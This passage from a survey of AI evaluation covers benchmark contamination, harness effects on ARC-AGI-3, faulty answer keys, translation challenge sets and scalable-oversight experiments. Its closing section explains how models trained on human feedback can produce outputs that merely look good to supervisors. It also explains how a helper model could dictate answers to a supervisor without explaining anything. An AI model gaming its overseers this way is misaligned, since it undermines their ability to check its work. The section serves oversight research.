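It is also unclear what the weights imply about test scores. In a separate experiment, Zou and colleagues removed repeated instructions from image-and-text data. Scores improved in four of five test categories, in one case from 0.48 to 0.59, but the share of weight matrices in the healthy range fell from 61.6% to 58.9%.

Zou and colleagues also compare existing models. AndesVL and Qwen3-VL are both image-and-text models built on the same 4-billion-parameter language model. AndesVL scores slightly higher on DocVQA, a test of reading documents (96.0 to 95.3), but much lower on MathVision, a test of mathematics with pictures (27.1 to 51.6). A concentration on documents in AndesVL's training data could explain this pattern, but the two models differ in many other ways, and Zou and colleagues say that the comparison shows only an association.

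### A language and problems that no model has seen

*Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) describes a 2023 test in which Tanzer and colleagues put a grammar book of Kalamang into a language model's prompt and asked for translations. Kalamang is a Papuan language with so little written text that the model was unlikely to have learned it in training, so any success seemed to show that the model had learned the grammar from the book.

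A grammar book contains both explanations and translated example sentences. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock and colleagues (2024) separated the two, using one prompt with only the book's explanations and another with only its examples. One example is "Bal se sorat koraru" ("The dog has bitten the fish"). In the accompanying key, *bal* is "dog", *se* marks something that has already happened, *sor* is "fish", the ending *-at* marks the object, and *koraru* is "bite".

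They concluded that nearly all the improvement in translation came from the example sentences. A model that has this example and the Kalamang word for "man" can translate "The dog has bitten the man" by replacing one word, without understanding an explanation of how Kalamang marks objects. This is still generalization to a new language, but it is much less than learning a grammar from a description. Using an unfamiliar language rules out memorized translations, but it took a second experiment to show which part of the prompt the model used.

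Kalamang is also useful as a test only for a limited time, because the grammar is a published book and later models may train on it or on discussions of the test.

An open problem in mathematics has no solution that could leak into training data until someone solves it. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, tests models on unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. People or AI systems have since solved 17 of the problems, all after June 2026, the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model that Epoch AI had tested. The tested models therefore cannot have memorized these solutions, although partial results may have been in their training data.

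### Private tests and the harness

Test builders can also keep ordinary questions secret, as Epoch AI does with most of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. However, a private test is not always secret from everyone. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. Anyone can play 25 of the games online, but the main scores come from a set that the organizers do not publish. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

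OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the harness caused much of the failure. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using *compaction*, which summarizes old messages instead of deleting them, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

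OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but the organizers then found a similar effect themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives results for OpenAI's next model under two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps its private reasoning and uses compaction. OpenAI lets users set how much a model reasons before it acts, so there are several scores for each:

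| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from the same model and the same games on the same day. The amount of reasoning hardly affects the score with the Provider Adapter, but it affects the score a lot with the Standard harness, where a little reasoning is worse than none. One possible explanation, which ARC Prize does not test, is that a model with no private reasoning writes its reasoning in its notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

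News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The technology site TNW also did this and later explained the mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

Researchers can reasonably disagree about which score better measures the model. Human players remember their thoughts between moves, which is a good argument for using the Provider Adapter to preserve the model's reasoning. The adapter is also closer to how OpenAI's customers use the model. But outsiders cannot read the preserved reasoning, and comparisons between companies are hard to interpret if each model is tested with its own software. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and now reports both scores.

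On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation praised Astra's ability to "solve novel environments". Such a claim must include the harness to be precise. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, so Astra and that harness together clearly generalize to new games of this kind. With only its own notes, the model generalizes less reliably. In a third harness, Astra could also run code, and wrote small programs such as a maze solver. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

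ARC Prize points out that even the 99.9% applies only to games with fixed rules and definite goals. Keeping a test secret does not prevent a developer from training on many similar games. Astra may not have been trained on these particular games, but outsiders do not know how unfamiliar the type of game was.

### Wrong answer keys

A test can be wrong even if it is new and private. SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a description of a problem in the code, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks to remove faulty ones.

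OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks turned out to have serious faults:

- In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests demand details that a correct fix does not need. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions, so a working fix with another name fails.
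- In 18.8%, the tests check for things the description leaves out. One description covers a single bug, while its tests cover three.
- The other 5.1% have various other faults.

The faulty tasks number 82, or 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who solved every fairly solvable task might score about 84%. But in a Hacker News discussion of the audit, *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, a co-creator of SWE-bench put the top score at 93.9%. A model with that score fails only about 30 tasks, so it must pass at least 50 of the faulty ones.

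A model might guess some of a task's hidden requirements, but it may also have seen them before. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

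To look for leaks in other models, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three reproduced parts of the description or the original fix. Gemini did so from a task's ID number alone. Some of these fixes are only a line or two long, so a good programmer might write the same code independently. That explanation is much less plausible for Claude's word-for-word quotation of a programmer's comment. OpenAI also reports evidence that models do better on tasks they have seen, but does not estimate how much this raised the overall scores.

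OpenAI stopped reporting results for SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited SWE-bench Pro too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

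The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro and fail about 144. Even by the lower count of 200 broken tasks, they must pass at least 56 that are broken. Some of these may have tests that are too lax, so faults can raise a score as well as lower it. The engineers chose lax tests as the main fault for 9.4% of the whole benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%.

The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was less likely to find lax tests, which accept bad code. Most tasks with such tests would have been among the other 362. An audit that starts from failures will tend to show that a model is better than its score.

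FrontierMath had an even larger problem. Epoch AI had estimated, after a second review of a random sample, that about 1 in 20 of its problems contained an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review with the help of AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI put the share with errors at 42%:

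| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

The first estimate was probably too low because the problems are hard. A typical one takes a specialist several hours, and a reviewer who does not solve it completely may miss a mistake in the answer. Answer keys are therefore hardest to check on the benchmarks that are difficult enough for current models.

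Scores rose on the corrected set but the order of the models stayed roughly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch AI's announcements. On ImageNet, too, the ranking was more reliable than the scores. A faulty key also lowers the highest score that correct answers can earn. If 42% of the answers in a key were wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem would score 58%, and an observer might conclude that progress had stalled.

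### Errors in the audits

The software that alters questions and scores answers can also contain bugs. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded the bugs they made while auditing five safety benchmarks with two open models. They made some edits to the questions that should change the answer and some that should not, and checked whether the models responded accordingly.

In one case, a program changed the labels of the answer options in one file, but the scoring program built its questions from another, so the altered questions never reached the model. On two benchmarks, every such change was lost, and the models looked perfectly stable. In a study like that of Barker and colleagues, the same bug would instead make a model that answered correctly look as if it had failed, because the answer key would change while the question stayed the same.

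Another program searched each model's text for its answer. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it recognized only 44% of the answers and counted the rest as wrong. If an alteration changed how the model phrased its answers, the score changed too, even if the answers stayed the same.

A score can also mean the opposite of what it appears to mean. Each item in CrowS-Pairs is a pair of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. The scoring program treated the more stereotypical sentence as the correct choice, so one model's score of 99%, which looked like excellent fairness, meant that the model had preferred the stereotype almost every time.

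Uncertainty estimates can also be wrong. Researchers make them by repeatedly drawing random samples of the questions and recomputing the result. They have to draw each original question together with its altered versions, because a hard question is usually hard in every version. Li and colleagues at first drew them separately, which made their uncertainty estimates unreliable.

Some results are ambiguous even without a bug. On BBQ, a test for social bias, a fair model should give the same answer when the question mentions a different social group. One model's answers never changed, but it scored 34% on questions with three options, about what guessing would give. It may have been fair, or it may not have understood the questions.

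Li and colleagues introduced one of the bugs while fixing another. Their new scoring program for ToxiGen, a test on toxic language, compared the probabilities of two answers but searched only the model's 50 most likely words. Usually neither answer was among them, so the program defaulted to the more common label. This again made it appear that changes in wording never affected the models' answers. The researchers noticed the bug only when they looked at the probabilities for individual questions.

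This single case study does not show how common such bugs are. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark could reach the researchers' highest grade of evidence, because the researchers had not fully implemented two of the six required checks. They recommend that auditors publish a log of every bug they find, including the wrong numbers it produced and how much the fix changed them.

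## Challenge sets written to make systems fail

Even a test with fresh questions and a correct answer key can miss a serious weakness, because the overall score is an average. Suppose one sentence in 200 contains an idiom. System A scores 90 on every sentence, while system B scores 0 on sentences with idioms and 90.5 on the rest. B's average is $0.995 \times 90.5 \approx 90.05$, so B ranks first even though it fails on every idiom. A larger random test would only make this ranking more certain.

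A challenge set instead consists mostly of sentences that an ordinary test contains only occasionally.

### One problem per sentence

For *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (2017), Isabelle, Cherry and Foster wrote 108 short English sentences that are hard to translate into French. Each tests one structural difference between the languages. For example, "John misses Mary" becomes "Mary manque à John", with the names swapped. Nearly all the words occurred at least 100 times in the training data, so rare words can't explain the systems' failures.

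Three native French speakers answered a yes/no question about each translation, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject, and ignored any other errors. All three gave the same answer for 89% of the translations.

| System | BLEU on a standard WMT test | Challenge sentences right |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 34.2 | 31% |
| Phrase-based, with extra French text | 36.5 | 32% |
| Neural | 36.9 | 53% |

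(Phrase-based systems, which were standard before neural networks, piece a translation together from stored translations of short phrases.)

The extra French text added 2.3 BLEU points but only one percentage point on the challenge set. The neural system scored only 0.4 BLEU points higher than the system with the extra text, but 21 percentage points higher on the challenge set. Someone who looked only at BLEU would have missed most of this improvement.

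The comparison may favor the neural system, however, because Isabelle and colleagues used their knowledge of what phrase-based systems get wrong to choose some of the sentences. A set based on the weaknesses of neural systems might have given a different result. On six common idioms, the first phrase-based system got three right and the neural system got none.

Google's neural system, which had far more training data, got 68% of the sentences right. It correctly translated all six sentences like "The girl whom he was dancing with is rich", which the other systems all got wrong. In French, "with" has to move forward in these sentences. But Google's system failed all three sentences like "John misses Mary".

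Many of the categories have only three sentences. By the calculation behind the rule of three, a perfect score on three random sentences is compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. Google's system correctly handled a French construction for actions like brushing one's teeth in the first and third person, but not in the second. A few correct answers are therefore weak evidence that a system has learned a rule of grammar, although a consistent failure tells developers where to look.

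### Tests that accept several correct answers

Writing the sentences and judging the translations by hand is slow. *Automating Behavioral Testing in Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Sperber and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT for both steps. For each of several properties, such as physical units or currencies, ChatGPT generated 1,000 sentences, each containing one example of the property, and then listed the acceptable translations of that example.

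Suppose the English sentence is "I ran 3 miles" and the accepted German translations of "miles" are "Meilen" and "mi". "Ich lief 3 Meilen" passes because it contains one of them, and "Ich lief 3 km" fails because it contains neither. The rest of the sentence can have any wording, which avoids the main problem with a single reference.

These tests found errors that would barely affect an average score. One system translated "1.366 billion" into German as "1.366 Milliarden", which is a thousand times too large because German uses the full stop to separate thousands. Another translated part of the web address www.scientificjournal.org into Spanish. A commercial system with the best overall scores did poorly on whole numbers in Spanish because it wrote 12,577 with a comma. The comma is normal in some Spanish-speaking countries, so whether it is an error depends on the intended readers.

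The lists of acceptable translations were incomplete at first, especially for units, large numbers and currencies, so some correct translations were marked wrong. Ferrando and colleagues checked samples by hand and corrected the lists, after which few errors remained.

The method worked badly for idioms. They have too many good translations to list, so a program checked whether any part of the translation was closer in meaning to a correct version than to a literal one. Of 100 German translations that passed this check, 59 were wrong, as were 50 of 100 Spanish ones. An idiom test needs a more precise description of what counts as an error.

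### Predicting which texts are difficult

A behavioural test covers only the problems its designers thought of. In *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025) tried to find difficult texts without first deciding what makes them difficult. They define a text's difficulty, for a given system and target language, as the score that people give to its translation, with a lower score meaning a harder text.

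Their best predictor was Sentinel-src, a language model fine-tuned on human scores of earlier translations. Its only input is the source text. An earlier version was meant to measure how much a metric could learn about scores without access to the translation.

They tested several predictors on WMT24 data using Kendall's $\tau$, which is roughly the share of text pairs that a predictor orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly.

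| Method | Average $\tau$ |
|---|---|
| Best possible with one ranking for all systems and languages | 0.224 |
| Sentinel-src-24 | 0.182 |
| Length of the text | 0.121 |
| GPT-4o, when told the target language | 0.080 |
| Rarity of the words | −0.040 |

Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.182 means ordering about 59% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a poor prediction for any individual text, but the best possible result is only about 61%, because different systems have trouble with different texts.

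A weak predictor of difficulty can still help select hard texts from a large collection. When Proietti and colleagues simulated this selection on the WMT24 texts, those that Sentinel-src-24 predicted to be hardest had clearly lower human scores than a random selection. Selecting by length, or by a language model's estimate of difficulty, was hardly better than selecting at random.

The best system for each language at WMT24 almost always scored between 90 and 100, so WMT's organizers needed harder texts. For WMT25 they used *difficulty sampling*, in which a model predicted from the source text alone how badly systems would translate it, and the organizers kept the documents it predicted would be hardest. A system's score could therefore fall from WMT24 to WMT25 even if the system had improved. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, describes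 human evaluations of one system on the 2024 and 2026 tests. For languages with plenty of training data, the 2024 test was much easier and nearly solved. However, the two evaluations took place in different months with partly different annotators.

Choosing texts by predicted difficulty also changes what a test measures. Sentinel-src-24 favors long texts (its predicted difficulty has a correlation of 0.66 with length), though it doesn't seem to favor garbled ones. It also predicted some systems' scores better than others, so the texts it selects might be unusually hard for the systems it predicted better.

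Selecting texts that machines translate badly may also make human translators look better, because those texts are probably less difficult for people. In the WMT24 data, the average $\tau$ between text difficulty for two machine systems was 0.15 to 0.22, but it was at most 0.14 between a machine system and the human translator.

### The Last Translation Benchmark

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) asked people to find cases where translation systems fail. Their Last Translation Benchmark came out in September 2026 with 3,456 items in 109 languages. About 94% are texts, and the rest are images, recordings or videos. The name is a deliberate exaggeration, and the organizers plan to keep adding items.

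To submit an item, a contributor enters a source text and a correct translation. The platform then shows translations by up to ten systems. The contributor looks for a serious error that these translations share and writes rules that a correct translation must satisfy, 1.8 per item on average. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checks each translation against each rule.

The platform accepts a submission only if at least eight of the ten systems fail one or more rules and the human translation passes every rule. A second contributor who knows both languages then checks that the item is fair and that the error matters.

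One item is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", to be translated into Czech. The usual Czech word for a nurse is *sestra*, which is feminine and also means "sister". Only men can hold a men's record, so the plural *sestry* is wrong. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it. The human translator wrote *zdravotníci*, a masculine word closer to "health workers".

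This is a case of underdetermination. Always translating "nurse" as *sestra* is correct whenever the nurse is a woman and usually seems acceptable when the text doesn't mention gender, so a system that has learned this shortcut will look competent on nearly any random sample of sentences about nurses.

The verification rule for this item is that the word should not be *sestra* or similar, because that implies the nurses are women. A language model that would make this mistake in its own translation can still apply the rule, because it only has to look for a word. Zouhar and colleagues consider this the main advantage over a general judge, which may miss an error for the same reason that the translator made it. But the rule covers only one part of the sentence, so a translation that wrongly gave the distance as 200 metres would also pass.

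The main results come from an evaluation subset of 911 texts, selected partly because they are especially difficult. Qwen 3.7 Plus produced the scores in the first two columns below, checking the rules for the first and rating each translation's general quality for the second. For the last two columns, 22 people scored a sample of 317 items before and after reading the rules.

| Translator | Passes all rules | General judge | People, before reading the rules | People, after reading the rules |
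|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.8% | 81.7 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.9% | 87.2 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.8% | 89.7 | not scored | not scored |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14.9% | 82.8 | 61.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 12.6% | 91.6 | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 9.3% | 81.2 | 57.7 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.2% | 82.1 | 52.9 | 39.5 |
| Google Translate | 1.6% | 66.0 | 39.4 | 27.7 |

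As a general judge, Qwen rated ten of the 29 systems above the human translations and ranked its own translations first. Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the same role, rated only its own translations above the human ones. Models also favored their own translations when checking rules, but usually by much less.

People and the rule checks ranked the translators in almost the same order. They disagreed only about Qwen 3.7 Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, whose translations people scored nearly equally. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate also varied little, from 37.4% to 43.8% across six verifiers. However, two of the smaller verifiers probably misapplied some rules, because they failed about 10% of the human translations, all of which had passed on submission.

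### Lack of ability or failure to notice

A system that writes *sestry* may be unable to produce a better translation, or it may have overlooked the word "men's". To find out which, Zouhar and colleagues gave language models the verification rules along with the text.

| What the model received | Passes all rules | General judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text | 7.2% | 68.5 |
| The text and rules it had written itself | 12.9% | 69.5 |
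| The text and the contributor's rules | 89.8% | 86.0 |

They conclude that the models can usually satisfy the rules but can't identify the difficulty in advance. They attribute the small gain from self-written rules to the extra reasoning that writing them requires. The general judge wasn't shown the rules, so its higher score suggests that the contributors' rules improved the translations themselves.

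Many rules contain the answer, which weakens this conclusion. In one French item, "mon pain" (literally "my bread") is slang for a crush, and the rule states this. A model that had never seen the expression could pass by copying the rule, which would only show that it can follow instructions. Such a model also couldn't have written the rule itself, so the low result with self-written rules could come from either missing knowledge or inattention.

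Missing knowledge is probably a common cause of failure on this benchmark. Two linguists labelled a sample of the items by what makes them difficult, and a language model then completed the analysis. It produced 986 labels for cultural references and 453 for slang.

Other rules reveal much less of the answer. One Italian item reads "Come si dice formaggio in inglese?" Most systems translated it as "How do you say cheese in English?", a question that contains its own answer. These systems can surely translate *formaggio*, since they wrote "cheese", but they failed to leave the word in Italian. For a pun, a rule may say only that the translation must also be a creative pun, so the model has to work out nearly all of the answer itself.

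Some arithmetic shows how much the answers in the rules could matter. Let $g$ be the share of items whose rules give the answer away, and suppose that the models passed all of these. Their pass rate on the other items would then be

$$\frac{0.898 - g}{1 - g}$$

If half of the items have such rules, this is 80%, and without any rules the pass rate on the same items was at most $0.072/0.5 \approx 14\%$. Pointing out the problem would then have helped a lot. If four fifths have them, the figures are 49% and at most 36%, and the effect could be modest. Zouhar and colleagues describe rules of both kinds but don't count them.

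A better experiment would give the models hints of increasing strength. For the sentence about the nurses, the first hint might be only that one noun needs care, the second that the noun's gender matters, and the third that the nurses are men. Researchers could also ask the models separately whether the nurses are men or women. A model that answers "men" but still writes *sestry* can infer the nurses' gender but did not use it to choose the noun.

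People also missed some errors, or cared less about them than the contributors did. Before reading the rules, they scored the human translations only 4.4 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and afterwards 22.7 points higher. Reading the rules may have helped them notice more errors, or led them to take minor ones more seriously. Everyone scored the translations first without the rules and then with them, so the experiment can't separate these effects from each other or from the effect of scoring the same translations again.

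Whether a model fails from inability or inattention matters little to someone who relies on the translation, because a reader who doesn't know the source language can't supply the rule. It matters more to a developer. If the models mostly miss problems that they could solve, training them to reread the source carefully might help, whereas fixing errors caused by unfamiliar slang requires more knowledge.

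### Why the scores are so low

Contributors kept only the items that most of the ten systems shown to them failed, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate of 41.9% doesn't mean that it mistranslates most sentences. At most two of the ten systems could pass each item, so their average pass rate at submission couldn't exceed 20%, however good they were. With Qwen as verifier, the ten systems averaged 12.7% on the evaluation subset.

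The number of discarded attempts would be a better guide to how often systems fail. Contributors made an average of ten attempts for each valid item. Some attempts were probably revisions of the same text, so this ratio isn't a failure rate. But it suggests that even people trying to break the systems usually needed several tries.

The items are also hard for systems that weren't used to select them. The best of these 19 systems, GPT-5.6 Luna, passed 19.3% of the items. This is only moderate evidence that the items would be hard for a very different kind of system, because many of the 19 are closely related to the systems that contributors saw, or are weaker.

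Selection also partly explains the human score, because the platform accepted an item only if its human translation passed. The human translations had a further advantage because the person who wrote each one also wrote its rules. The separate scoring by people is better evidence. The human translations still came first in that scoring, but the margin was small until the scorers read the rules.

Scores on later versions will be hard to compare with these. The organizers plan to update the systems that contributors have to beat, so that new items remain difficult. Models could then keep scoring 40% on each new version even if translation improved every year. Measuring progress would require running old and new models on the same version and checking for contamination, since the items and rules are public.

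### Automatically generated difficult texts

Generating difficult texts with a program takes less work than recruiting hundreds of contributors. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) start with an ordinary English sentence and repeatedly replace words. They use Sentinel-src to estimate which replacements would make the sentence harder to translate.

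Hard-to-translate sentences found in this way are often nonsense. One version of the method, ATO-Direct, therefore allows only whole English words and penalizes bad grammar. Another, ATO-TwoPhase, first makes the text as hard to translate as possible, then repairs it by choosing words that a language model rates as more probable. In one example, the first phase turned "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today", and the second phase turned that into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

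| English text | xCOMET score of translations | Translation quality, rated by people | Grammar, rated by people | Plausibility, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.93 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Paraphrased by a model | 0.88 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Two words replaced by Qwen | 0.86 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| ATO-Direct | 0.86 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| ATO-TwoPhase | 0.82 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

(People rated on a scale from 1 to 5, with a margin of error of about 0.2 to 0.3. They rated translations by one system, NLLB, while the xCOMET scores are averages over three systems.)

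The more difficult texts are also much worse English. With ATO-TwoPhase, grammar fell by 1.6 points, while translation quality fell by 0.4, within the combined margin of error. These texts were slightly more predictable to the language model than the originals, so optimizing for predictability didn't make them natural to people.

The correct translation of a generated sentence is often unclear. For example, one sentence reads "it was my cable to assist you today", and NLLB's Czech version translates "cable" as "telegram", which makes as much sense as the English. A failure on such a sentence is weak evidence of how the system handles text that someone would write. xCOMET may also be less accurate on odd text, since its scores fell for the paraphrased sentences even though people saw no loss of quality.

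Kalikman and colleagues acknowledge the loss of naturalness, and Zouhar, who worked on both projects, gives it as a reason for collecting examples from people instead. The Last Translation Benchmark also has some contrived items, such as an English sentence without vowels that must be translated into a German sentence without vowels.

A compromise is to have a language model adapt human-written items to new target languages. Zouhar and colleagues tried this with 100 items and five languages. A Hindi idiom that mentions "a difference of 19 and 20", meaning a negligible one, was as hard to translate into Czech as into English, because the systems took it literally in both cases. But a rule about gender endings is useless in Chinese, which doesn't have them. Automatic checks kept 48% of the adapted items, and reviewers accepted 64% of those, so about 31% were usable. The method could make the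 benchmark much larger, but people would still have to review every item.

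## Experiments that hide the correct answers from the trainer

Every item in the Last Translation Benchmark has a known correct translation. For some other tasks, nobody can produce or recognize the right answer, so anyone training a model on them can't directly check whether the training worked. Researchers therefore practise on tasks with known answers. They keep the answers out of training, teach the model in some other way, and use the answers only afterwards to check whether it generalized as they intended.

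### A translation that nobody can check

In 2020 Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, used translation to explain the problem. Suppose there is plenty of text in English and in Klingon, but no translations and nobody who reads both. A language model trained on all of it would become fluent in both languages. In some sense it would have what it needs to explain a Klingon story in English, but it isn't clear how to train it to do so.

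The usual method is human feedback, in which people compare two outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely. But a person who can't read Klingon can't tell which of two English explanations of Klingon is more accurate.

Another method is debate, in which two models argue for different answers and split their disagreement into smaller questions until a human judge can settle one. Suppose one model claims that "qapla" means "great success" and the other says it means "minor success". They could cite sentences that contain the word, but each sentence is weak evidence, so the judge would have to weigh many of them. The models would also have to agree on what the other words in each sentence mean, which may be no easier. And they may be unable to cite the evidence at all, just as someone fluent in Spanish can't list every text that taught them a word.

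Christiano's own idea was to train a helper model that assists a person in predicting Klingon text. If the helper explains the words well, the person should predict better. However, the helper could also copy the Klingon model and dictate the next word, which would give excellent predictions without explaining the words. Ruling this out requires a prior judgement about which helpers are plausible, and Christiano knew of no credible way to express one for complex programs. He called the idea a vague hope and left open whether anything like it would work.

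He expected the situation to become common. A model might confidently predict that a business plan will make money, based on patterns spread over more data than any person has read, and its users would have to decide whether to trust the prediction.

### When two separate bodies of text determine a translation

One might doubt that the English and Klingon texts even contain enough information to fix a translation. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, worked out conditions under which they do. (They had sperm whales in mind.) Their illustration uses three Welsh sentences and four English ones:

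| Welsh | English |
|---|---|
| bwytaodd siarc siarc | sharks eat salmon |
| bwytaodd eog bennog | salmon eat herring |
| bwytaodd siarc eog | sharks eat sharks |
| | herring eat mysidacea |

The rows don't correspond, but one can still work out most of the words. "Bwytaodd" occurs in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only "siarc" occurs twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in English. "Eog" is the only other animal word that occurs with "siarc", so it should mean "salmon", and "bennog" then means "herring".

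In general, let $f_\theta$ be a candidate translator and $\rho(y)$ a measure of how plausible an English text $y$ is, which could come from a language model. Given Klingon texts $x_1, \dots, x_m$, the method picks the translator whose outputs are most plausible overall:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \prod_{i=1}^{m} \rho\big(f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a bound on this translator's error for artificial languages in which each sentence states a link between two things, such as which animal eats which. English covers $n$ things with $d$ links each on average, and the other language covers $r$ of them. The agreement $\alpha$ is 1 if both languages state the same links among the things they share and 0 if their links are unrelated. With at least 99% probability, the error is at most of the order of

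$$\frac{\log n}{\alpha^2 d} + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{r \log n}{m}}$$

The second term shrinks as the amount of text grows, but the first does not. If sharks and seals had exactly the same links, for instance, no amount of text would reveal which was which. A richer language, with a larger $d$, makes such coincidences rarer. If the agreement halves, $d$ has to be four times as large to keep the first term the same.

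They also analyze a case with no grammar, where all the two languages have in common is that some nonsense, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", appears in neither. There the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate translators. If the method can choose from too many, some of them will turn every Klingon sentence into plausible English that means something else. Christiano's difficulty with the helper is similar, since in both cases the result depends on excluding overly complex candidates in advance.

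The bounds assume that the correct translator is among the candidates and that a computer can find the most plausible one, though that search may be intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues checked the bounds only on synthetic languages, one with ten things to talk about, and say their models aren't meant to describe natural language accurately. Their results give some reason to think that the Klingon text could determine a translation, but don't show how to get a fluent model to produce it honestly.

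### Experts who stay out of the training

Ajeya Cotra's 2021 post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* proposes studying this kind of problem with existing models that are, or could be, better than people at a particular task. In the version known as *sandwiching*, the model's abilities lie between those of two groups of people. The less able group supervises the training, and the more able group checks the result.

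For example, people who can read only the abstracts of scientific papers might train a model to answer questions about the papers, and people who have read the full papers would then judge its answers. Similarly, English speakers who don't know Finnish could supervise a Finnish-to-English translation system with whatever aids they can think of, and professional translators would score it at the end.

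The separate check is essential. Critics of Cotra's proposal argued that a project judging its success by ordinary human feedback will fail, because training on feedback favors outputs that look good to the people giving it. A reader who doesn't know Finnish might be happy with a smooth translation that leaves out a "not". The experts would catch the error, at least as long as they are clearly better than the model.

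### A weak model as the supervisor

Experiments with two groups of people are slow, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the less able people with a small model. Their experiments at OpenAI have three steps:

1. They fine-tune a small model on correct answers. It then labels new examples, with some errors.
2. They fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on these labels.
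3. For comparison, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling.

The main measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong score} - \text{weak score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak score}}$$

If the small model scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is $15/30 = 0.5$. A student that copied its supervisor would get 0, and one that did as well as a student trained on the correct answers would get 1. The measure is unreliable when the gap between the small model and the ceiling is small. With the small model at 80% and the ceiling at 82%, a chance difference of one percentage point in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.5.

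Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining computation differed by up to a factor of ten million. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
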